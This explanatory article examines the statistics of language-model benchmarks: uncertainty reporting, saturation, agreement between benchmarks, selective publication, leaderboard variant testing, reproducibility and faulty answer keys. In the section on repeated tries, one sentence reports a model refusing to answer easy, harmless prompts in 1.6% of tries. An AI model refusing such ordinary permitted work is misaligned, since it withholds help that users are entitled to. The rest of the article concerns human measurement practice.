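Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than it seems. Miller recommends the central limit theorem for benchmarks with many questions, and they accept that the approximation works well with thousands. They decline to name a cut-off because it depends on the scores and on how the questions are related. For Larch, with 150 right answers out of 198, the two approaches give similar intervals: 69.8% to 81.7% using the central limit theorem and 69.3% to 81.2% using Wilson's method. The choice matters much more for a 30-problem contest, or for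 a model scoring close to 0% or 100%.

### How often do researchers report uncertainty?

Most papers that introduce a benchmark leave these calculations out. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers with new language-model benchmarks, published at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Because this figure covers either method, the share that ran a statistical test may be lower, though the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* page mentions only tests when it gives the figure.

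Bean and colleagues found the 445 papers by searching 46,114 conference papers for keywords, screening the 2,189 matches with a language model, and having experts check the remaining 522. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement across all questions was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The 16% could therefore be off by some percentage points, but the true share is unlikely to be a majority. The figure covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, not how often companies report uncertainty when they launch models.

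Miller assumes that the items are a random sample of the questions people care about. In the same review, only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling for any of their items, and 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get.

*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating the quality of benchmarks, had already called for better reporting before these numbers appeared. One of its criteria was that developers report statistical significance for at least one model. They could meet it by, for example, running the test with more than one random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) and reporting how much the results varied. The criterion was undemanding, since testing a single model shows how noisy a benchmark is but not whether it can separate two models.

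### When the best models can no longer be told apart

As a benchmark becomes saturated, the gaps between the best models become too small to detect with the number of items it has. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They took most of the benchmarks from developers' reports and highly cited papers, and recorded the top five models' scores on each.

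Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth model with the noise in that gap. It takes three steps:

1. Calculate the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores with the unpaired formula, but replace the number of items, n, with its square root.
2. Divide the gap between the two scores by this standard error to get a ratio, R.
3. Calculate the index as exp(−R²), which is 1 when the gap is zero and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

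By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. Fourteen of those had an index of 0.9 or above.

The square root in the first step has a large effect on these numbers. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to look unsaturated just because of their size. But with the square root, a benchmark of 198 items counts as if it had 14. If Cedar were first on such a benchmark with 83% and Rowan fifth with 80%, the index would be 0.96 (very high saturation). With the true number of items, it would be 0.55 (moderate). When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the true numbers of items, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category,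 out of five. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for estimating how many are saturated.

A high index doesn't always mean that models have mastered a benchmark either. Five models scoring 30% would produce as high an index as five scoring 95% if their results were close enough together. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation, and point out that a new kind of model could end it. In practice their index cannot distinguish stagnation from mastery, because it uses the best score so far in place of the highest possible score. Errors in the answer key can also make the highest possible score lower than 100%.

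Of the properties the study examined, age and the number of items were the most consistently associated with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age remained one of the strongest factors in a model that included all the properties. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the number of items is part of the index. With the same gap between first and fifth place, a longer test gets a lower value.

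Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that expert curation makes benchmarks more resistant to saturation and that keeping test questions private does not. Both conclusions are tentative. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as the puzzle collection ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated for a long time. But expert-made, crowdsourced and synthetic benchmarks differed considerably in age, so it is hard to separate the effect of curation from that of age. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison has too little power to rule out even a large benefit from privacy.

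### What repeated tries reveal

When the best models all score close to 100%, one way to get more information from the same items is to test whether a model succeeds every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this purpose. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers gave every prompt to 18 models six times.

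They used these six tries to calculate ordinary accuracy and a much stricter score, the probability that a model gets all 16 tries right when it has four on each of the four prompts in a family. For each prompt, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is 1 if the model got all six right, one in three if it got five right, and one in 15 if it got four right. The family's strict score is the product of these chances for its four prompts. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore lowers its strict score by two thirds but its ordinary accuracy by only about 4%.

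The five best models had ordinary accuracies of 96% to 98%, but their strict scores, which count a prompt only if the model passes all 16 tries, ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Some drop is expected because 16 tries offer 16 chances to fail, but its size depends on how a model's failures are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ordinary accuracy, at 97.8%. If its failures had been spread evenly over all tries, it would have passed all 16 on only about 70% of prompts. It did so on 92.4%, because it failed a few prompts almost every time and answered nearly all the others correctly on every try. Running each prompt once would not have shown whether the failures were spread evenly or concentrated in a few prompts.

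This is the same division between questions and answers as in Miller's formula. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest from prompts on which its results varied. Running a task several times and comparing the answers can help a user if the model sometimes gets it right, but not if it always gets it wrong.

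Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from a panel had failed it at least once, so the benchmark concentrates on known weaknesses and its scores do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after prompt collection ended, which makes it less likely that the selection put particular models at a disadvantage. The strict score also magnifies rare events that have little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of tries, which alone lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

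Whether the strict score separates models better than ordinary accuracy depends on the noise as well as the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in ordinary accuracy and 29.4 points behind in the strict score. The published error bars and the unpaired formula give margins of about 3 and 9 points respectively, so both gaps are significant, the strict one more clearly. Between the two best models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the gap grew from 0.5 points, with a margin of about 2, to 5.5 points, with a margin of about 7. Even with 3,264 answers from each model, this calculation does not show which of the two is more reliable. A paired test on the 136 families might, since both models answered the same prompts.

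## What can be concluded when models are tested on different benchmarks?

In public collections of scores, most pairs of models share few benchmarks, and developers partly decide which ones by choosing which results to publish. Both facts limit what anyone can conclude from the scores, even if they are all accurate.

### How many benchmarks do two models share?

Suppose the scores in a matrix are scattered at random, with a fill rate of f. Any given model then has a score on any given benchmark with probability f, and two given models both have one with probability f². This gives:

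expected number of shared benchmarks = number of benchmarks × f²

If scores were spread at random across models and benchmarks, the expected fraction of benchmarks that two models share would be the square of the fill rate, and so much smaller than the fill rate itself. In the full May 2026 matrix from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 7.6% of cells hold a score, so two models would share about 2 of 316 benchmarks, and one pair in six would share none. In the filtered version, with a fill rate of 23.3%, two models would share about 7 of 133. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) includes only developer-reported scores, for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. At its fill rate of 10.3%, two configurations would share 1.6 benchmarks.

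Real scores cluster on popular benchmarks, which raises the average overlap. In a table of 100 benchmarks where every model has ten scores scattered at random, two models share one benchmark on average. If every model is instead tested on the same five popular benchmarks and five random others, two models share 5.3 on average, although the fill rate is still 10%. The extra overlap comes entirely from the five popular benchmarks, so almost every comparison in the table depends on them.

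Overlap also depends on how many scores each model has. If scores were scattered at random among 316 benchmarks, two models with 60 scores each would share about 11 benchmarks on average. Two obscure models with ten scores each would share 0.3 on average, and 72% of such pairs would share none. Popular benchmarks increase overlap for obscure models too, but not for those whose developers report mainly on their own tests.

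A few shared benchmarks may show which model did better on each one, but they provide little evidence about which is better in general. The sign test counts wins and calculates how often two equally good models would produce a record at least as lopsided. With two shared benchmarks, one of two equally good models would win both half the time. With five, one would win all five 6.25% of the time, so no record of wins on five or fewer benchmarks can be significant at the 5% level. With seven, a model has to win all seven, because equally good models produce a record of 6–1 or better 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of each gap can detect differences that the sign test misses, but it requires assumptions about how gaps vary between benchmarks. All such tests treat the shared benchmarks as an independent random sample of the tasks people care about. Many benchmarks resemble one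 another, so the evidence is weaker than these calculations imply.

Comparing two models that share no benchmark at all requires knowing how their different benchmarks relate to each other.

### How many models does it take to compare two benchmarks?

The overlap formula also applies to benchmarks, the columns of the matrix. If the scores were scattered at random, two benchmarks in the full May matrix would share about one of the 188 models, and two in the filtered matrix would share four or five of the 84. So few shared models provide very little evidence about whether two benchmarks agree.

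Researchers usually measure agreement by correlating the models' scores on the two benchmarks. To find the uncertainty in a correlation r from n models, statisticians convert r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

They then go 1.96 standard errors either side of z and convert both ends back into correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.8, this gives:

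| Shared models | 95% interval for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 42 | 0.66 to 0.89 |
| 84 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.8 across eight models could come from two benchmarks that are nearly interchangeable or from two that are barely related. Each benchmark in the filtered matrix has at least eight models, but two benchmarks with only eight each will usually share fewer than eight. Even the last row overstates the precision, because the formula assumes that the models are independent, and five companies made most of the 84 models.

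People who build benchmarks cite a high correlation with an established benchmark to show that a new one measures what it should, and a low correlation to show that it measures something new. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, examined how much these claims depend on arbitrary choices, using more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. They mostly used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

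Tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included, which means the two benchmarks ranked between 83% and more than 99% of model pairs in the same order. With the smallest sets of models, the standard deviation of tau across random choices of models approached 0.25. Tau also depended on the reference benchmark. The second version of Alpaca, a test of how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although those two agreed well with each other (0.87).

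Benchmarks also agree more easily when the models differ widely in ability, since almost any benchmark will rank a large recent model above a small old one. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed much less on models next to each other in a ranking than on randomly chosen models. They also report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three, the part of the ranking that gets the most attention.

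They advise using at least ten randomly chosen models, comparing a new benchmark with an average of several established ones, and judging its agreement against how well other benchmarks agree with that average. Together these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Judging by the table above, ten models is still a bare minimum.

A low correlation can come from noise alone. If the reliability of a benchmark is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models, then:

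observed correlation = true correlation × √( reliability of A × reliability of B )

Two benchmarks with a reliability of 0.8 would correlate at only 0.8 even if they measured exactly the same ability. A low correlation between two short benchmarks could therefore mean either that they measure different things or that they measure the same thing unreliably.

High correlations are ambiguous for a different reason. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, so a new benchmark can correlate well with a respected one without testing the same skill. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* reports "uniformly high" correlations across 32 models and 89 benchmarks from diverse domains.

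Testing more models does not help if the selection is unusual. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face used to rank openly available models on six benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, had a rank correlation of about +0.5. Among 188 mostly well-known models with more detailed results, the correlation was −0.64, with a 95% interval of −0.71 to −0.54. The interval is narrow, but it describes only models like those 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size. But after they controlled for size, the correlation was −0.63 among the 188 models and +0.32 among all 4,576, so something else about the selection must matter too.

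### The benchmark lottery

When benchmarks disagree about close rivals, the overall winner depends on which benchmarks go into the average. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and recalculated the ranking for every possible subset of tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

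They found similar instability on two other benchmarks. On the Long Range Arena, which compares model designs for handling long inputs, the design with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks they listed. On VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks, the rank correlation (tau) between a single task's ranking and the overall ranking averaged about 0.6, and for some tasks the correlation was negative.

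Dehghani and colleagues argue that the choice of tasks can steer a whole field. If the standard tasks happen to suit one type of model, researchers will spend more time improving that type, and it will pull further ahead. For example, seven of the eight tasks in the older benchmark GLUE require judging how two or more pieces of text relate, which favours designs that process them together. But the SuperGLUE result does not show how much of the instability comes from real differences in skill. Many of the 55 models were variations on one basic design, and if their true scores were close, sampling error alone could change the winner.

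Sha and Zhao repeated this kind of test on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights for its six benchmarks and recalculated the ranking each time. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When they kept the weights close to equal, the top model still changed in 12% of draws. The official leader, which had the best average of the six scores, ranked 441st on MATH.

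Removing a benchmark can change which model ranks first, even when the benchmark adds almost no information. The rankings on two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so an equal-weight average in effect counted one ability twice. Without MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place. But nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, and the overall tau between the old and new rankings was 0.95, so in this case the published table was useful for identifying strong models but not for picking the best one.

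Double counting matters less in a large collection, because each benchmark has less effect on the overall ranking. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to their table of 148, the 354 configurations moved by an average of about two places in an equal-weight ranking. A larger collection doesn't remove a bias that many of its benchmarks share, however.

Some ways of combining benchmarks also make the comparison between two models depend on which other models are in the table. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare benchmarks to elections in which the tasks vote for models. They draw on Arrow's theorem from voting theory, which implies that systems based only on rankings are sensitive to irrelevant candidates. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's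 is 1.6, so A is ahead. If a third model comes last on the three tasks A won and between B and A on the other two, adding it raises A's average rank to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6. B now leads, although neither model's scores have changed. Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem but gives more influence to benchmarks with a wide spread of scores.

Zhang and Hardt also found a strong trade-off in existing benchmark collections. A varied collection covers more abilities, but the more the tasks disagreed with one another, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to irrelevant changes.

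### Publishing only some of the results

Developers now test each model on so many benchmarks that some will probably look impressive by chance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* counts 40 rows of language benchmarks in the launch results for Qwen3.5 and 43 rows for Kimi K2.5. Suppose Larch and a rival are equally good on each of 40 benchmarks. At the usual 5% level, Larch has a 2.5% chance of a significant win on each one, and its rival has the same. If luck on one benchmark is unrelated to luck on the others, then:

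chance of at least one false win for Larch = 1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 64%

There is an 87% chance that at least one of the two models gets a false win. A company that wanted to advertise a significant lead over an equally good rival would usually find one.

The probability is lower if the errors are positively correlated, for instance because benchmarks share questions or because the same prompt format happens to suit Larch. If the errors on every pair of benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the probability falls from 64% to about 29%. The high correlations between benchmarks described above mostly reflect real differences in ability and do not imply that the errors are correlated, since two benchmarks can rank models in the same order while their sampling errors are unrelated.

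The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-positive risk by the number of comparisons. For 40 comparisons, it raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors. Each benchmark then needs slightly more than twice as many items to keep 80% power. Readers can apply the correction only if they know how many comparisons the company made, and they can't learn that from an announcement that lists eight wins.

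Selective publication also exaggerates real leads, just as Ana's lead over Ben looked too large whenever the teacher detected it. If Cedar is truly 3 points better than Rowan on each of 40 benchmarks with 198 items each, its lead will be significant in a paired test only when the measured difference is at least 5.4 points. On average, this happens on about eight of the 40 benchmarks, and the mean lead on those eight is 6.9 points, more than twice the true lead. With 1,300 items per benchmark, the lead would be significant on about 32 of the 40, and would average 3.4 points on those.

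If the company published all 40 results, the exaggeration would disappear. The average of the 40 measured leads would have a standard error of 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for a single benchmark of 1,300 items. Forty weak benchmarks can therefore support a strong conclusion about the average lead, as long as the disappointing results are included.

Correcting for unpublished results is much harder. Economists often use a method named after James Heckman, which models the decision to report a result together with the result itself. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied it to scores from Papers With Code. The method estimates the correlation between the unexplained part of the decision to report and the unexplained part of the score. In eight of 13 attempts, the estimate hit its limit of plus or minus 1, a known sign of failure. Others had opposite signs. The estimate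 was 0.87 for two versions of ImageNet, which would suggest that researchers tended to report good results, but −0.90 for machine translation. To work properly, the method needs a variable that affects whether researchers report a score but not the score itself. Page limits and dataset release dates might serve, but no one has yet made them work, so the size and even the direction of the bias remain unknown.

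*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically. It compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading lab had publicly reported a score with ten on which none had, and found no statistically significant evidence of either practice. This is weak reassurance, because a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect, and one lab's report was enough to put a benchmark in the first group.

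### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer can also select among models instead of benchmarks, by testing many variants of a model on one leaderboard and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena converts people's votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes against the lower-scoring model, and one with an 11-point lead just under 52%.

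Singh and colleagues collected random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind anonymous models. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google over the whole period. Meta had 43 when the separate leaderboard for image tasks is included. They found no private variants from academic labs.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment on how much a provider could gain by submitting several variants of a model. Two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also reports a simulation, in which the gain was about 100 points from ten variants according to a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants according to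 the main text. These results conflict, and the higher figure is probably left over from an earlier version.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticised. The researchers disclosed that their experience as participants had prompted the study.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. By its own analysis, a provider that tested 50 variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage would shrink with new votes. Arena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional"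 until the model had 2,000 new votes after release.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread instead of using the Bradley–Terry model. The published version does simulate battles and fit that model to them. The note also objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and this still applies. Arena simulated identical variants, so its 11 points come from luck alone. That figure is plausible because, after 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues gave their variants different levels of skill, so part of their 50 points is a real advantage with Arena's voters.

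Whether that part is a problem depends on what people take the score to mean. Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help providers find their best model. But the variant that voters like best may not be the best at other tasks, and repeated testing gives a provider more of the voters' prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix with 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show that the win rate would rise as much with human voters.

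Both sides can be right about the identical copies. As Arena says, chance easily explains the 17-point gap, because the margins of error were roughly 20 points either way. But a provider that could publish the higher score and hide the lower one would still gain from that chance difference. New votes reduce the effect of this kind of luck, and an 11-point error after 3,000 votes would shrink to about 5.5 after another 3,000, but the unpublished scores would remain hidden. The programmer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first public reply for not addressing those scores, since they would show how consistently a company builds good models.

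The study also found that Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to voters, while officially listing only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two AI systems that were never paired if enough shared opponents connect them, but each retirement removes some of those connections.

On a benchmark with fixed questions, no new votes come in to dilute a lucky result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead would no longer be statistically significant. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so luck adds less to the best variant's score than it would if the variants were unrelated. In their scenarios, choosing the best of 27 related variants was equivalent to choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated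 ones. A lead then has to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors to be significant in their one-sided test, compared with 1.64 for a single variant.

They applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, comparing each of 395 models with the next one in the ranking. Given ordinary sampling error, 391 of the 394 leads were too small to be significant even if nobody had tested hidden variants, so private testing could make a difference to only three. This does not mean that the whole ranking is noise, because neighbours in such a long list are bound to be close.

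One of those three, the third-placed model's lead, would no longer be statistically significant if the developer had chosen from as few as three variants. The first-placed model's lead would remain significant after a choice from 27 variants only if every pair of variants had scores with a correlation of at least 0.85. The lowest correlations that Yang and Chen measured in public model families were below that level, but the variants in a private family could be more alike. Only the developer could check this, because no one else has the private variants' scores.

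## How often does anyone repeat a result or check a benchmark?

In a collection of about 102,000 published results, only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs have scores from more than one party. Systematic checks of benchmark questions are also uncommon. When researchers repeat a measurement or check an answer key, they often find problems, although some of the disagreements between scores are probably due to chance.

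### Who has measured the same thing twice?

The collection belongs to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project that gathers scattered results into one standard record. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with 101,955 results from 30 organisations. The results come through Every Eval Ever, a public repository, which takes in the output of three common harnesses, scores copied from leaderboards and direct contributions. Reuel and colleagues split each record into single scores and matched the different names that sources use for the same model, benchmark or metric. Their main findings have different denominators:

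| Finding | Counted among |
|---|---|
| 98.2% have results from only one party | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| 96.5% lack a setting needed for a rerun | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| 7.2% have parties that disagree by more than the threshold | The roughly 900 pairs with several parties |
| 51.9% disagree by more than the same threshold | 181 groups of scores from several organisations on the same metric |

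The 98.2% figure understates how often people repeat results for the models and benchmarks they care about most. The Microsoft collection had only 283 models in August 2026, so most of the 5,816 here must be little known. A single leaderboard of open models can add thousands, and few people have a reason to retest someone's minor variant of a Llama model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 166 of 401 models (41.4%) have results from at least two organisations. On the other 634 benchmarks combined, the share is about 1.5%.

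The collection also misses some repeats, because it contains only what contributors supplied and its software doesn't always match benchmark names correctly. In a sample of 200 names, the software was right 77.4% of the time. If it files one benchmark under two names, a repeated measurement looks like a measurement of a different benchmark. But some apparent repeats may not be new measurements, because one source, LLM Stats, aggregates other people's scores.

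In the collection Reuel and colleagues studied, most scores reported by only one source came from someone other than the model's developer, often a leaderboard that tests many models at once. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

The 96.5% refers to a short list of required settings, which for ordinary benchmarks includes only the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. Some of these results are easier to rerun than the figure suggests, because settings missing from the collection may appear in a harness's public code or in a technical paper. Others are harder, because a result can meet the requirement without any record of the prompt. The comparison between developers and outsiders is more informative. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, the outsiders' records contained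 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

The project also scored the median benchmark as having only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, mostly because of how the researchers built the collection. They took most of this information from ready-made summary cards, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card scored 93% for documentation and those without one scored 11%. The median benchmark has no card, so its score can be low even if its creators documented it well elsewhere.

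### How often do repeated results disagree?

The 7.2% and the 51.9% appear to be based on the same disagreements. About 65 of the roughly 900 pairs with several parties contain a disagreement, which gives the 7.2%. But most of the 900 seem to have no two scores on the same metric to compare, and including those pairs in the total in effect counts them as agreeing.

A better estimate is that at least about 43% of comparable pairs disagreed on some metric. Of the 181 comparable groups, 94 disagreed, and these belong to the 65 or so pairs. The other 87 groups can add at most 87 pairs, so at most about 152 pairs were comparable.

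These comparisons may mostly be between a developer's result and an outsider's. Reuel and colleagues' formula for disagreement compares types of reporter, not individual organisations, and the number of groups (181) is close to the number of pairs with both a developer's and an outsider's result (180). However, one of their examples is a disagreement between two outsiders, so it is unclear which definition they used.

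The threshold is 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 percentage points on most benchmarks, however many items they have. Suppose two parties run the same model in the same way on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. With the variance of 1/6 between answers from Miller's example:

standard error of the difference between two runs = √( 2 × (1/6) / 198 ) ≈ 4.1 points

The two runs will differ by more than 5 points over a fifth of the time. That rises to more than 60% of the time on a 30-problem contest and falls to less than 1% on 1,000 questions. Many models answer more consistently than this, so false alarms would be rarer for them.

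Some benchmarks are even noisier. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one unchanged set-up on LiveMCPBench, which tests how well agents use software tools on 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, two random runs would differ by more than 5 points about half the time. Some of the noise came from the grading, because a language model wrote new criteria for each task in every run and judged the agent by them.

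The threshold can also be too lenient. If the best models on a benchmark all score between 93% and 97%, two parties' scores for the same model could differ by 4 points without triggering it, even though that is the full gap between the first model and the last.

Some of the gaps between reported scores are far too large to be chance. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, LLM Stats lists 84.7% and the independent tester Artificial Analysis lists 98.9%. The gap is even larger for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, where Hugging Face reports 20.9% and the non-profit Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%, but this may be a labelling problem. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with between 1 billion and 90 billion parameters, and the example gives no size.

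Most scores in the collection have no second measurement, and where one exists, it often differs by several points. This does not show that half of all published scores are wrong, because the 181 groups are not a random sample, and Epoch AI's independent runs on GPQA Diamond match developers' published scores.

### Why do two parties get different scores?

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU in HELM, Stanford's shared evaluation project, and 48.8% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The questions were the same, but HELM checked which letter the model produced, while the leaderboard compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer choice. The prompts also differed slightly.

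*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that prompt format, the order of worked examples in a prompt and the harness version can change a score. More recent research has examined the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model and produces its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on four benchmarks with up to six engines each, keeping the model weights, prompts, hardware and settings the same and the temperature at zero.

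The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.5% with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular engine for running models on one's own computer. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between the best and worst engine had a median of 3.3 points and exceeded 5 points in seven cases.

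Pape and colleagues identified two reasons why scores differ between engines. Engines have different default settings for choosing the next word, which anyone who knows about them can correct. They also round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change one word early in an answer and then the rest of the answer. On a short benchmark, the effect of rounding is hard to distinguish from ordinary run-to-run noise. Changing the engine reversed the order of two models only once, on GPQA Diamond, and the new leader was ahead by a single question. The researchers also searched 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that few named the engine.

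Scores can also depend on how much reasoning a party allows. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, reports that reasoning models' accuracy on it rose with the length of their output up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and then fell. This result does not show the effect of a limit by itself, because models may write more on harder questions. But a party that cuts answers off at 4,000 tokens will probably measure a lower score than one that allows 16,000. Hosting companies that shorten replies have the same effect.

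The parties sometimes test slightly different versions of a model. Developers update models without changing the name, and volunteers publish compressed copies of open models, which are cheaper to run but can be less accurate. *Evaluation Cards* groups dated versions of GPT-4o under one name and compressed copies with the original. This makes more comparisons possible, but some of the disagreements it finds may reflect real differences between versions.

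The missing settings make it hard to tell which cause applies. Of the 213 GPT-5 results in the collection, 202 lack the temperature, the maximum reply length or both. To explain the 14-point gap on MATH-500, a reader would have to ask the two organisations, and LLM Stats may not have run the test itself.

### How can researchers find faulty questions?

Repeating a test can't reveal errors in the answer key if everyone uses the same key. Checking thousands of questions by hand takes a lot of work, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses models' answers to find the questions most worth checking.

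Their method starts from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. They show that if the average really captures everything about a model's ability, results must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance on every question, so results on any two questions should correlate positively across models. A wrong answer key can reverse this, because strong models give the true answer and lose the point, while weaker models sometimes pick the keyed answer by mistake. The researchers calculated each question's average correlation with the others and sent the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks to reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker.

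On the benchmark where the method did best of the nine, 42 of the 50 questions it flagged (84%) had real faults. *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an article by the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, wrongly presents 84% as the success rate across all nine. The method still saves a lot of work. On GSM8K, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as faulty, so 50 random questions would contain only four or five of those. The new method led an expert to 16 more faulty questions that the earlier review had missed.

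Many of the faults were in the scoring software. Truong and colleagues had a language model review the first 100 GSM8K questions and had humans check its verdicts. About 30 questions were invalid, and roughly 28 of those had grading problems, such as rejecting "$7.00" when the answer key had "$7". In ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exam questions, text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as three, so the correct option no longer existed.

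Correcting such faults can greatly change a ranking. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K by Vendrow and colleagues that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Such a large jump is possible because strong models answer nearly all of GSM8K correctly, so a few faulty questions can decide their order.

A sound question that tests an unusual skill may also correlate negatively with the rest, so experts have to make the final decision. The method cannot flag a wrong answer key that no model matches, because the scores on that question don't vary. The method's precision rose with the number and variety of models, and the researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The Microsoft collection averages about 12 models per benchmark, so most benchmarks could not meet this standard with the scores they have.

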